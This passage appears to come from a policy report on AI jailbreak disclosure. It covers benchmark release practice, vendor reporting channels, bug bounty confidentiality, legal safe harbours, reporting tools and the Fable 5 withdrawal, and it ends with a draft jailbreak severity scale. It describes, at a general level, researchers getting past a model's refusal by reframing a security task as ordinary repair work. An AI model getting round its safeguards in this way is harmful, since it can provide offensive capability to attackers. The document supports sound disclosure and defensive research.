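The industry consortium MLCommons took a more cautious approach in October 2026. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight open-weight systems on 264 harmful requests, both as written and altered with known jailbreaks. The average share of safe answers fell from 88.92% without an attack to 81.35% under attack, a drop of 7.57 percentage points that they call the resilience gap.

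The researchers published these results through graded release, which gives the public enough detail to understand the test and lets authorised auditors and researchers examine the rest under controlled conditions.

| Material | Public | For authorised reviewers only |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Broad categories | The specific attacks, the altered prompts and the code |
| Results | Each system's overall score, and scores by type of harm or attack averaged across systems | Each system's scores by type of harm or attack |
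| Automated judge | Its stages, scoring rules and measured error rates | The models it uses, their prompts and the decision thresholds |

Maple and colleagues treated every disclosure as irreversible and judged it by the worst realistic harm rather than the typical harm. They considered how severe and widespread the harm could be, whether it could be reversed, and whether the content had any lawful use. They also asked whether attackers mainly lacked information or materials, because publishing information matters less if materials are the main obstacle.

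These questions led MLCommons to different plans for the two most sensitive subjects. For weapons of mass destruction, specialised knowledge is a major obstacle to attackers, so MLCommons expects to publish only averages across systems. It was equally cautious at first about child sexual exploitation, but child-safety experts advised that results for individual systems would help organisations that respond to such abuse. MLCommons now expects to publish those results in later versions. The decision about what to withhold therefore depends on who could use the information to prevent harm, as well as on how severe the harm is.

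MLCommons required such sensitive results to come with margins of error. The first version couldn't meet this requirement because the automated judge made too many mistakes and each type of harm had only 24 original requests. If a system gave unsafe answers to 6 of 24 independent requests, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 45%. A bad score that was mostly due to chance could do a company real damage. MLCommons therefore withheld the detailed scores of individual systems for every type of harm, including those where publication would pose little danger.

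Before publication, MLCommons sent its preliminary results and disclosure plan to its working groups and outside experts. Under its policy, the developers of these open-weight systems could block publication only if their licences or terms prohibited benchmarking, and none did. This is a stronger process than the ethics statement in a typical attack paper. Davies and colleagues explain their choices in such a statement, as do Polyakov and Kuznetsov, but readers can examine the reasoning only after the paper is out.

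### A warning without the details

In a similar case, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December 2026 that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. Their statement doesn't name the affected algorithms, and the companies are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

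Unlike most jailbreaks, these weaknesses have a proper remedy. A newer set of standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, uses different mathematics and doesn't share them. But every organisation that relies on the old methods has to switch, and even Anthropic and OpenAI don't expect to finish until the first half of 2027. A warning without details works well here because people can switch without knowing what is wrong with the old methods, whereas most people have no similar option when someone jailbreaks a model.

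Even without the details, the warning gives attackers more reason to look for a weakness, and Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledge that other laboratories are also advancing. It is therefore uncertain how long an embargo on the details will delay attackers. Without the dates of discovery, outsiders also can't judge how quickly the companies reported the weaknesses or how long the public went without a warning.

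### What withholding costs

Other researchers can't fully check a result if the paper leaves out both the prompts and the model's answers. They can't tell whether the attack worked because of an unusual setting, or whether an automated judge counted useless answers as harmful. In the test of three commercial models, for instance, four of 15 conversations were reported to end in a jailbreak, but the public material doesn't show how much that rate depended on the wording of the prompts.

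The same problem affects the MLCommons benchmark. If its secret attacks were weak or out of date, every system would look more robust than it is. Three of the larger systems gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without one. Maple and colleagues suggest several explanations, including real robustness, errors by the judge and systems that failed to understand the altered requests. Outside researchers could investigate these explanations much more easily if they had the prompts. So far, one MLCommons member organisation has reviewed how the benchmark implements the attacks, which is helpful but less independent than a review by a critic.

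The affected company can make up for some of the missing evidence by confirming the result. Anthropic and OpenAI replicated the attack by Davies and colleagues, and a company has little reason to exaggerate a failure of its own safeguards. If the company disputes the result, an independent reviewer with access to the prompts and answers is more useful. Maple and colleagues recommend keeping timestamped records for such reviews. The records can also protect a researcher's claim to have found something first.

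Bieringer and colleagues suggest another way to check a result when the original model or data must stay private. A researcher could identify the underlying cause and demonstrate it on a public model with different data. For a jailbreak, the demonstration could use harmless requests that the public model had learned to refuse. Readers could then check that the mechanism works without seeing any dangerous answers. But they would also learn the mechanism, so this approach is suitable only when the researcher is willing to publish the general method.

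Many researchers instead offer their material on request. This is easy to arrange, but the author must decide whether a stranger is a legitimate researcher, often with little evidence. Researchers at well-known institutions will probably get access more easily than independent ones, and critics may have to ask the person whose work they want to challenge. A trusted third party could apply the same rules to everyone and keep the material available after the author has moved to other work.

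## Where can a bypass be reported, and what protects the person who reports it?

Coordinated disclosure begins with a private report, so the developer needs some way to receive one. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, examined 264 companies that sell AI products. Of these, 96 (36%) had no public channel for reporting a flaw, not even a security email address. Only 48 (18%) mentioned AI flaws in their policies, and most policies that mentioned jailbreaks excluded them.

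### How they counted

Piao and colleagues took the companies from the market research firm Gartner's product lists for nine AI categories. The lists cover the main vendors but omit many smaller firms that have only added a chatbot to an existing product. A preliminary look suggested that such firms hadn't yet written policies for AI flaws, so the 18% figure would probably be lower across all companies that use AI.

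For each company, they searched the company's own site, the wider web and the main bug bounty platforms, which host programmes that pay outsiders for reporting flaws. They may have missed some channels, but a researcher with a jailbreak to report would probably not find those either.

Their best-known figure, that companies accept jailbreaks in only 27% of the relevant policies, rests on just 11 cases. Companies accepted jailbreaks in three and excluded them in eight. If one of those exclusions had been an acceptance, the figure would have been 36%. About 1% of all companies in the sample expressly accepted jailbreaks.

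The largest group, 115 companies, had some way to report flaws but hadn't updated their policies to address AI. Some of them still fix AI flaws. The maker of the coding tool Cursor, for example, fixed a flaw that let attackers run code through the tool's AI agent. Model providers did better than the other companies. Only 8% had no reporting channel, and 48% had policies that mentioned AI.

Companies were much more willing to hear about other attacks on models. They accepted prompt injection, in which planted text hijacks someone else's AI system, in 10 of 14 mentions, and model extraction, which copies a model by studying its answers, in 9 of 10. Both can directly hurt the company or its customers. Google excluded jailbreaks partly because a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session". That is a fair reason to ignore a jailbreak that produces a rude joke, but not one that helps someone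 make a chemical weapon, which could harm other people.

Other companies gave practical reasons. OpenAI argued that model flaws can't be "fixed directly", and Meta excluded problems that "cannot consistently be reproduced". Both difficulties are real, since fixes to safeguards are usually partial and the same prompt may work only some of the time. But they seem to be stronger reasons to refuse payment for a report than to refuse to read it.

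### What the largest developers accept now

OpenAI and Anthropic have since added or expanded routes for jailbreaks, but each covers a narrow subject. The table compares four of them.

| Route | Who can use it | What it accepts | Highest reward | Terms on publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Bio Bounty Program | Accepted applicants | Universal jailbreaks for biology | $50,000 | Non-disclosure agreement |
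| Anthropic's Model Safety Bug Bounty | Accepted applicants | Universal jailbreaks for biology | $35,000 | Non-disclosure agreement, which also covers jailbreaks Anthropic has fixed |
| Anthropic's public form | Anyone | Universal jailbreaks for biology | None mentioned | None mentioned |
| Anthropic's channel for Claude Fable 5 | Anyone | Jailbreaks for hacking | Unpaid | No non-disclosure agreement; the researcher coordinates the timing with Anthropic |

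Anthropic runs the Fable 5 channel on the bug bounty platform HackerOne. The terms in the table come from Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who consider the channel much more transparent than the usual programme. They would like Anthropic to open a similar channel for reporting bypasses related to weapons of mass destruction.

The public form appears in Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting*, as it stood in January 2026. Anthropic also excludes jailbreaks from its ordinary bug bounty but accepts them by email if the report contains enough detail to reproduce the problem. A researcher outside the bounties can therefore send a weapons jailbreak directly to Anthropic, but without any clear assurance about legal protection or publication. Barton-Cooper and Gleave slightly overstate the problem when they write that such a researcher has nowhere safe to send one directly to developers.

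OpenAI's public route is narrower. The Safety Bug Bounty that OpenAI (2026) launched in March focuses on AI agents, leaks of proprietary information and ways around account restrictions. An attack that hijacks an agent must work at least half the time to qualify. Jailbreaks are out of scope, although OpenAI may reward other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have a specific remedy. Many jailbreaks would fail the second condition because fixing them requires a better classifier rather than a single correction.

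Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. However, *FLARE-AI* reports that Google's programme accepts three of the four categories of prompt attack that Google defines, but directs content violations to other channels.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the reporting tools inside Google's product. With one, the user can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, but gets no receipt. Another is a form for explaining why the content is illegal in the user's country, with a warning that Google may not act. Neither has a place to explain how the jailbreak works, which a developer would need to know to block other uses of it.

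SpaceXAI's bounty refers people to a safety email address. Barton-Cooper reported a chemical weapons jailbreak to that address and received only an automated reply. Such an address would count as a reporting channel in a survey like Piao and colleagues', so their 36% probably understates how often a reporter gets no useful response.

### The dispute over confidentiality

Bounty participants accept broad limits on what they can tell others. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) applied its non-disclosure agreement to all prompts, completions, findings and communications. Under Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, participants may say that the programme exists and that they take part in it, but they need express permission to disclose a jailbreak, even after Anthropic has fixed it. Anthropic may indefinitely use and publish the data they submit.

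Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that these agreements protect the companies' reputations more than they protect the public. The restrictions have no end date, unlike the traditional embargo in software security. The companies also decide how serious a jailbreak is, using criteria that the public can't see. A participant whose report they reject is still bound by the agreement.

Better-connected researchers have some of the same problems. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many developers before release. In its experience, developers listen but dispute the severity of its findings, set their own timetables for repairs and don't guarantee that they will act.

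There are good reasons to keep the prompts and answers in Anthropic's programme secret, possibly forever. Participants see the test questions, and those who succeed also see detailed answers about biological threats. A jailbreak that the developer has fixed may work again after a small change, as some of the altered attacks did in Peng and colleagues' experiment. Anthropic's stated reason for its agreement, "to protect Program confidentiality", hardly explains why the programme needs so much confidentiality.

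They are much weaker grounds for hiding that a safeguard failed, or how long the repair took. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a narrower agreement that would keep full prompts and harmful answers confidential but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed period. It would also let researchers inform governments and any other developer whose models have the same weakness.

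The exception for other developers seems especially important. Barton-Cooper and Gleave consider it unclear whether a bounty participant may now tell a second company about a jailbreak that also works on its models. In its ordinary bug bounty, Anthropic already tells researchers they are free to report similar flaws to other organisations and promises never to restrict this. The Fable 5 channel has a comparable rule. A leaked biology jailbreak could do more harm than most software flaws, but reporting one privately to another developer's safety team is a small risk compared with leaving that developer's model exposed.

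Strict terms may also deter capable people. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, questions why anyone would sign such an agreement to tell a company what is wrong with it, especially when the company may not pay. Commenters on the forum Hacker News made similar complaints about the GPT-5.5 bounty. One said the work suited their interests but the agreement was a lot to ask. A few comments can't show how many researchers stay away. Anthropic has written that someone without a legitimate, well-paid way to report a jailbreak may have a reason to sell it.

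Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may explain developers' silence. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that a company that documents a danger may create evidence of its own negligence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also note that OpenAI testified in April 2026 for a bill to limit liability for mass harm from AI, though it later retreated from that position. The testimony shows that liability matters to developers, but it doesn't show that any of them ignored a report because of it. Ignoring reports would also be legally risky, since the people who sent them can usually prove they did.

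### The burden of sorting reports

If these flaws need long-term work, as Google believes, each report is unlikely to bring a quick fix. But that is a poor reason to refuse reports, because Google can still learn from them which attacks work today.

A more practical objection is that someone has to sort the reports. The AI Security Institute's *From bugs to bypasses*, written with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explores how far methods from software security can help. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the two agencies broadly welcomed the OpenAI and Anthropic bounties but warned that managing reports could take considerable effort. They also cautioned that having a bounty programme doesn't in itself make a model safer, and that a developer should have sound basic security before starting one.

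The agencies recommend a clear scope, so that participants know what counts as success. Developers should first look for weaknesses themselves and deal with them, or they will pay outsiders to find the obvious ones. Reports should be easy to track and reproduce, for instance with a unique identifier for each conversation and a tool for sharing it.

A narrower scope can reduce the time a developer spends on reports for each serious jailbreak it finds. Suppose a developer receives 2,000 reports a month, of which 20 describe serious jailbreaks. If reproducing each report takes an hour, the developer spends 100 hours for every serious one. If a narrower scope cuts the total to 200 without losing any of the 20, the time falls to ten hours.

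Developers can automate some of this work. Anthropic used an automatic grader in its public challenge, and a similar program could run each reported technique on a fixed set of questions before a person reads the report. The workload is therefore a good reason to keep the scope narrow and use standard forms, but a weak reason to have no reporting channel. The agencies left open how public reporting programmes should be, what rewards they need, and how companies should handle attacks that work on several models.

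### The legal risk

Anyone who tests a hosted model for jailbreaks without the developer's permission usually breaks its usage policy, because testing involves asking for prohibited content. The most immediate danger is a ban, which stops the research and can also cut the person off from a tool they need for other work. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* describes companies that block safety research through restrictive terms or suspend researchers who report flaws. Reporting a jailbreak may make a ban more likely, because the details a developer needs to reproduce it also show that the reporter broke the rules.

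US law adds uncertainty. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, prohibits accessing computers without authorisation. In 2022, the Department of Justice announced that it would no longer bring charges under this law for good-faith security research, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* (2026). But Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop that the policy doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research.

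A researcher who gets a chatbot to reveal another customer's data has clearly found a security flaw. It is less clear whether the policy protects a researcher who gets it to write racist abuse or explain how to make a toxin, because no computer's security has failed in the usual sense. The policy also binds only federal prosecutors, so companies can still sue under the same Act.

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits people from getting around technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. The Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions every three years, and one protects good-faith security research. In the review that ended in October 2024, petitioners asked for another exemption for research on bias and other harmful behaviour in generative AI. The Librarian refused because the Copyright Office advised that the obstacles the petitioners described came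 mainly from companies' control of their platforms, not from Section 1201.

This reasoning suggests that copyright law is not the main problem for people who jailbreak a model with ordinary prompts, but it gives them no firm protection. It also leaves account bans to the companies. The next set of exemptions is due in October 2027.

Some material is illegal to possess whatever the researcher's purpose. If a jailbreak makes an image model produce child sexual abuse material, saving the output as evidence or attaching it to a report may be a crime. Of the 12 reporting systems *FLARE-AI* surveyed, only the AI Incident Database gave guidance on this.

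### What a safe harbour covers

A safe harbour is a promise not to sue, prosecute or ban people who test a system in good faith. Some versions cover only lawsuits. Piao and colleagues found a safe harbour clause in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI and 18% of those that didn't. Together, these shares work out to about 54 companies, or a fifth of their whole sample.

A researcher who tests for jailbreaks can easily fall outside such a clause. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, Anthropic promises not to take legal action against people who make a good-faith effort to follow the policy. It excludes red-teaming and adversarial testing of its models from the policy's scope, but a few lines later it welcomes reports of jailbreaks by email. The policy therefore doesn't clearly protect someone who sends such a report from legal action, though Anthropic may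 well never sue them.

Anthropic also reserves "final and sole discretion" to decide who acted in good faith. The Knight First Amendment Institute's 2024 proposal, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, criticised this wording at Anthropic and Meta because it could deter honest researchers. Anthropic's bug bounty still contained it in May 2026, but OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" after seeing an early draft of the proposal. None of the seven developers examined in the proposal offered comprehensive protection.

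In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) published a standard safe harbour for AI research that any of its customers can adopt. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI testing as authorised and to take no legal action over it. The company also grants limited exemptions from its terms of service and promises to support researchers if someone else makes a legal claim over authorised work.

The promise of authorisation is valuable because the hacking law depends on whether access was authorised. The exemption from the terms of service covers testing that would otherwise break a model's usage policy, though the word "limited" leaves room for disagreement about account bans. Because the text is standard, researchers don't have to interpret a different promise from every company.

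HackerOne's safe harbour standard covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls. Someone who tests the same jailbreak on five companies' models needs permission from all five, and may also need it from another firm if one of the models runs inside that firm's product. No company can authorise anyone to possess child abuse material or promise that prosecutors won't bring charges. A safe harbour also doesn't oblige the company to fix the flaw, pay for the report or agree to publication.

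The usual definition of good faith needs some adjustment for universal jailbreaks. Under Anthropic's policy for ordinary software flaws, researchers should go no further than they must to prove a flaw exists. One harmful answer proves that a jailbreak works, but proving that it is universal requires answers to many different questions. The developer may dismiss a report as narrow if the researcher stops early, but continuing means collecting more dangerous material and looking less innocent.

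The biology bounties solve this problem by giving accepted participants a fixed set of questions and permission to ask them. Anthropic also provides free access to a test version of its latest model and safeguards. A safe harbour for everyone else could similarly offer a public set of harmless questions that the safeguards deliberately block. Researchers could then show that a bypass works across many questions without obtaining anything dangerous, though the developer would still need to check whether it works on real weapons questions.

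### One report for many recipients

A 2024 workshop on outside testing of AI led to proposals that Longpre and colleagues published in 2025. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, participants called for standard reports of AI flaws, disclosure programmes at AI companies, and better infrastructure for sharing information about flaws.

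Progress on the second measure has been uneven, as described above. For the other two, Longpre and many of the same collaborators built FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting tool that they released in July 2026. Before building it, they compared 12 existing systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta.

The existing systems collected very different amounts of information. OpenAI's form on the platform Bugcrowd had four required fields, while one from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, had 18 to 20. Most forms also left out details that developers need. A report might give the model's name, for example, but not its version or whether the person used it through a website or another company's product. Only two organisations asked whether the flaw was already public, although this largely determines how quickly the developer has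 to act.

Only three of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports. Anonymity matters most to people without a safe harbour, because they can't rely on a promise not to sue. But it offers limited protection to people who report jailbreaks of hosted models, since a developer that receives the exact prompt may be able to find the account that used it.

FLARE-AI begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the tool directs the person to the proper authorities and doesn't accept the material. Otherwise, it shows only the questions relevant to that kind of flaw. The person must fill in six fields and can fill in up to 30 to give more detail.

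The tool then produces a machine-readable report and suggests which developers, databases and coordinators should receive it. The reporter decides who receives it, and can also download the report and send it without the tool. By default, FLARE-AI keeps no copy on its server, so it holds no central archive of unfixed jailbreaks that an attacker could steal.

This could save a good deal of time. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more. However, when the tool was released, it was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations that had agreed to receive them.

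One of its connections is to VINCE, the platform that the CERT Coordination Center uses to handle reports of software flaws. Specialists there can take up a report with the affected companies and issue the public identification numbers that security teams use to track flaws. This gives an unknown researcher the backing of an institution that companies already deal with.

FLARE-AI can deliver a report to a company but can't make the company act on it, and some likely recipients exclude jailbreaks from their programmes. Its designers had security researchers use prototypes to report real flaws they had found earlier, which helped the designers fix confusing terms and add missing options. The designers haven't yet measured whether the tool leads to more reports or faster repairs. Making reports easy to distribute also makes leaks more likely.

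### Sharing between developers

Members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed in March 2025 to share attacks. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists jailbreaks among the flaws the agreement covers, and its *Progress Update* reports that member companies have exchanged whole repositories of them. The agreement keeps the exchanges confidential and is designed to comply with competition law, which might otherwise make rivals reluctant to cooperate.

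*FLARE-AI*, by contrast, found little evidence that developers share the reports they receive with competitors. Both accounts may be accurate, because outsiders can't see confidential exchanges. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore ask the Forum to publish how much its members use the agreement. Even a yearly count of shared jailbreaks and of the companies that fixed them would help settle the matter without revealing any methods.

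The Forum's limited membership is another limitation. In June 2026, its executive director, Meserole (2026), told a congressional subcommittee that the Forum had six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. SpaceXAI and the Chinese developers of the leading open-weight models are not members. Outside researchers also can't submit anything under the agreement, so a jailbreak has to reach one member company before the others can learn about it.

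The Forum wants to share information more widely, including with governments. Its May 2026 brief called for clearer frameworks and protections for companies that share information, and described how a developer might voluntarily brief an agency on early red-teaming results (Frontier Model Forum, 2026). Such protections would be useful, but they wouldn't help an independent researcher who finds a flaw.

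### An independent clearinghouse

Barton-Cooper and Gleave would prefer an independent organisation to handle jailbreaks for the whole industry. It would check who researchers are, accept their reports all year and grade them by a common standard. It would then tell every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under an embargo long enough for a reasonable repair. Afterwards, it would pay the researcher a reward from a fund that the developers finance, and help with publication. It would also publish figures on how many jailbreaks each model had and how long the repairs took.

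The clearinghouse would solve several problems with the present bounties. A researcher would sign one agreement instead of several, and a company couldn't keep a failure secret indefinitely by controlling the only channel. But the clearinghouse would hold a collection of working jailbreaks, which would make it a target for thieves. It would also depend on money and cooperation from the companies it grades, so its funding rules would need to protect its independence.

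The US government also has a clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, which President Trump established by executive order in June 2026. The White House (2026) describes it as a system for receiving and prioritising software vulnerabilities and coordinating repairs. The announcement doesn't mention jailbreaks. According to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* (2026), the Treasury manages it, and its main purpose is to find and fix flaws that AI tools can discover, before attackers exploit them.

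Gold Eagle could still provide part of a system for reporting jailbreaks. Its platform for outside reports comes from the same Carnegie Mellon institute that runs VINCE, which is already connected to FLARE-AI. To cover jailbreaks, Gold Eagle would need people who can judge dangerous biology and chemistry, and developers would have to agree to act on the reports. Some researchers may also hesitate to give a working jailbreak to a programme that involves the Department of War.

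### What European rules ask for

The EU has gone further in limiting how long a developer can delay publication. Companies can sign its code of practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and the code has a chapter on safety and security for the most advanced models. Signatories agree not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent external evaluators for testing a model and publishing the results, as long as the evaluators meet conditions such as not misusing private data and not deliberately disrupting the service.

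Evaluators must also follow the developer's disclosure procedure, but that procedure normally can't delay publication for more than 30 business days after the developer learns of the findings. The delay can be longer in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase a serious risk. A working jailbreak for biological weapons would probably qualify, but a general account of how a safeguard failed might not.

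This is far more generous than the American bounties' open-ended confidentiality. But the promise concerns evaluators who are given access by a developer to monitor its model, and it is doubtful whether someone who finds a jailbreak from an ordinary account would count. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign in 2025.

ETSI EN 304 223, a European standard for the security of AI systems, is less specific but applies to more companies. It requires developers and operators to publish a clear and accessible policy for disclosing vulnerabilities. If all the companies in Piao and colleagues' sample followed it, the 96 without a channel would have to create one. A company could apparently still meet that requirement with a policy that excludes jailbreaks, as many existing policies do.

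## Who decides how serious a jailbreak is?

Developers must decide how urgently to act on a jailbreak report, and governments must decide whether to intervene, but they have no agreed measure of severity. In June 2026, Anthropic and the US government judged one jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 so differently that the public lost access to the model for almost three weeks.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5

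Anthropic released Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which Anthropic says finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to everyone. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive security programme.

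Within days, researchers at Amazon got past Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws. Amazon called administration officials on the night of Thursday 11 June to report this, according to Feedbagel's *Amazon alert leads White House to force takedown of Anthropic's Fable 5*, a summary of press coverage. In that account, the researchers had reached portions of the Mythos model that threatened national security.

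At 5:21 p.m. the next day, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check nationality, so it shut off access for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent the letter. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that the government had provided only verbal evidence of a jailbreak.

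The think tank CNAS reports in *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) that the administration described its source as a "highly credible trusted partner". CNAS adds that the Commerce Department acted after Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable the model. This suggests the two sides had been in contact before the order, but Anthropic mentions no earlier request in its statement.

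Anthropic argued that if every developer had to recall a model over one narrow jailbreak, new releases would essentially stop. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

The company also asked bug bounty expert Katie Moussouris to review the Amazon report. In her account, which software developer Willison (2026) quotes, the researchers used code with known or deliberately planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to look for security problems in the code but complied when they presented the task as ordinary repair work. According to another post by Willison, Moussouris told The Atlantic that this was "the model working as intended" and that Anthropic wasn't paying her.

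News outlets summarised her verdict differently. Fortune (2026) wrote that she had found the jailbreak easy but thought Fable's value to defenders outweighed the risk. Techzine wrote that she thought no jailbreak had occurred. It also reported that she was the only outside expert to have read the report, and that more than a hundred security experts wanted the government to withdraw the order.

On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

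### What did the technique unlock?

The two sides disagreed about whether the technique had reached anything dangerous. Anthropic's answer depends on how it sorts hacking-related requests. Its classifiers should block clearly criminal work, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk work that both attackers and professional testers do, such as developing exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw). Anthropic considers scanning public systems lower-risk, and debugging and repairing simple flaws benign.

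No classifier can separate these groups perfectly, so Anthropic deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless. It calls these requests the safety margin, and made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A wide margin frustrates users, but it also means that someone can get past the classifier without reaching anything dangerous. Anthropic calls such a bypass minor, and says that every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by the end of June was of this kind.

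Finding flaws is hard to classify under this scheme. Anthropic considers it low-risk if other widely available models can find the same flaw, and high-risk otherwise. It therefore tested other models on the flaws described in Amazon's report. Many less capable models also found them, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, even Claude Haiku 4.5.

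These tests are good evidence that the answers in the report gave attackers little or nothing new. They are weaker evidence about whether the technique could unlock more, because Amazon's researchers used known and planted flaws, which other models can often find. A better test would use flaws that Mythos 5 can find and weaker models can't. Anthropic wrote that the technique exposed no unique Mythos-level abilities, but it described no such test.

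The demonstration code also counts against the claim that the technique reached only the safety margin. Anthropic lists exploit development as high-risk work and aims to block the automatic generation of exploits. The code lay outside the margin by that standard, even though weaker models could write it. It may still have had an innocent use. According to Moussouris, the researchers turned the model's output into scripts for testing the repairs, and such scripts often have to attempt the attack that the repair should stop.

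This dispute may understate how much success other testers had against Fable 5. CNAS, citing Anthropic's documentation, reports that the UK AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to long tasks with AI agents within days. This doesn't necessarily contradict Anthropic's statement that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, because a jailbreak can work in long tasks without working on most kinds of request. But the words "narrow" and "universal" don't describe whether a jailbreak works in long tasks or how quickly testers developed it.

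### The new classifier

Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the behaviour described in Amazon's report. It stops that technique in over 99% of cases, and Anthropic says the few remaining answers may not contain enough detail to help an attacker. The 99% figure covers only that technique, so it doesn't show how well the classifier handles variations.

The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. When it blocks a request, the system notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. But in Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8 was one of the models that could find the same flaws. If those tests are right, the change hinders attackers very little, and most of the inconvenience falls on programmers fixing ordinary bugs.

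Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* describes the remedy as a single filter tuned to one technique. This is hard to reconcile with either side's position, because a filter seems unnecessary if the technique was harmless, and one narrow filter seems too little if it exposed abilities that threatened national security.

Before the government lifted the controls, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reviewed the safeguards. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, reports that CAISI independently verified the 99% figure. Anthropic wrote only that CAISI's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

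### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published an early draft of a scale for rating jailbreaks related to hacking. It was developing the scale with Glasswing partners, including Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which had reported the jailbreak. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), with levels for low, medium and high severity in between. Each level should be several times more serious than the one below.

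Anthropic scores a jailbreak on four axes. Two measure what an attacker gains, and the other two measure how soon the jailbreak could cause serious harm.

| Axis | What it measures | Lowest scores | Highest scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Nothing that widely available tools can't already do | Expert-level results, or a large saving of time for experts, with severe consequences |
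| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on | One software flaw | Many distinct offensive tasks |
| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort and skill a person who knows the technique needs to produce a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential | Already public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

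*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a middle level of discoverability for techniques that people can find with standard red-teaming.

The first axis, capability gain, concerns expertise in hacking, while the third, ease of weaponisation, concerns expertise in getting results from language models. Capability gain is lower if the model produces many useless answers and only an expert can pick out the good ones, because the attacker still has to supply the expertise.

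Anthropic adds the four scores to get a total,

$$T = C + B + W + D$$

where $C$ is capability gain, $B$ is breadth, $W$ is ease of weaponisation and $D$ is discoverability. The total determines a provisional CJS level. If $C$ is 0, however, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0 regardless of the other axes.

Anthropic can raise the provisional level but not lower it, and gives three examples of good reasons to raise it. One is an especially dangerous result, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software, even if the technique that found it is narrow or unreliable. Another is a jailbreak that exploits something so basic to the model that a fix will take a long time. The third is a jailbreak that becomes much more dangerous when combined with other unfixed ones.

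In two worked examples that Mitchell reports, Anthropic gives a rating of CJS-4 to a publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks. It gives CJS-0 to a harmless example of SQL injection, a well-known way of attacking databases, because the example comes from common tutorials.

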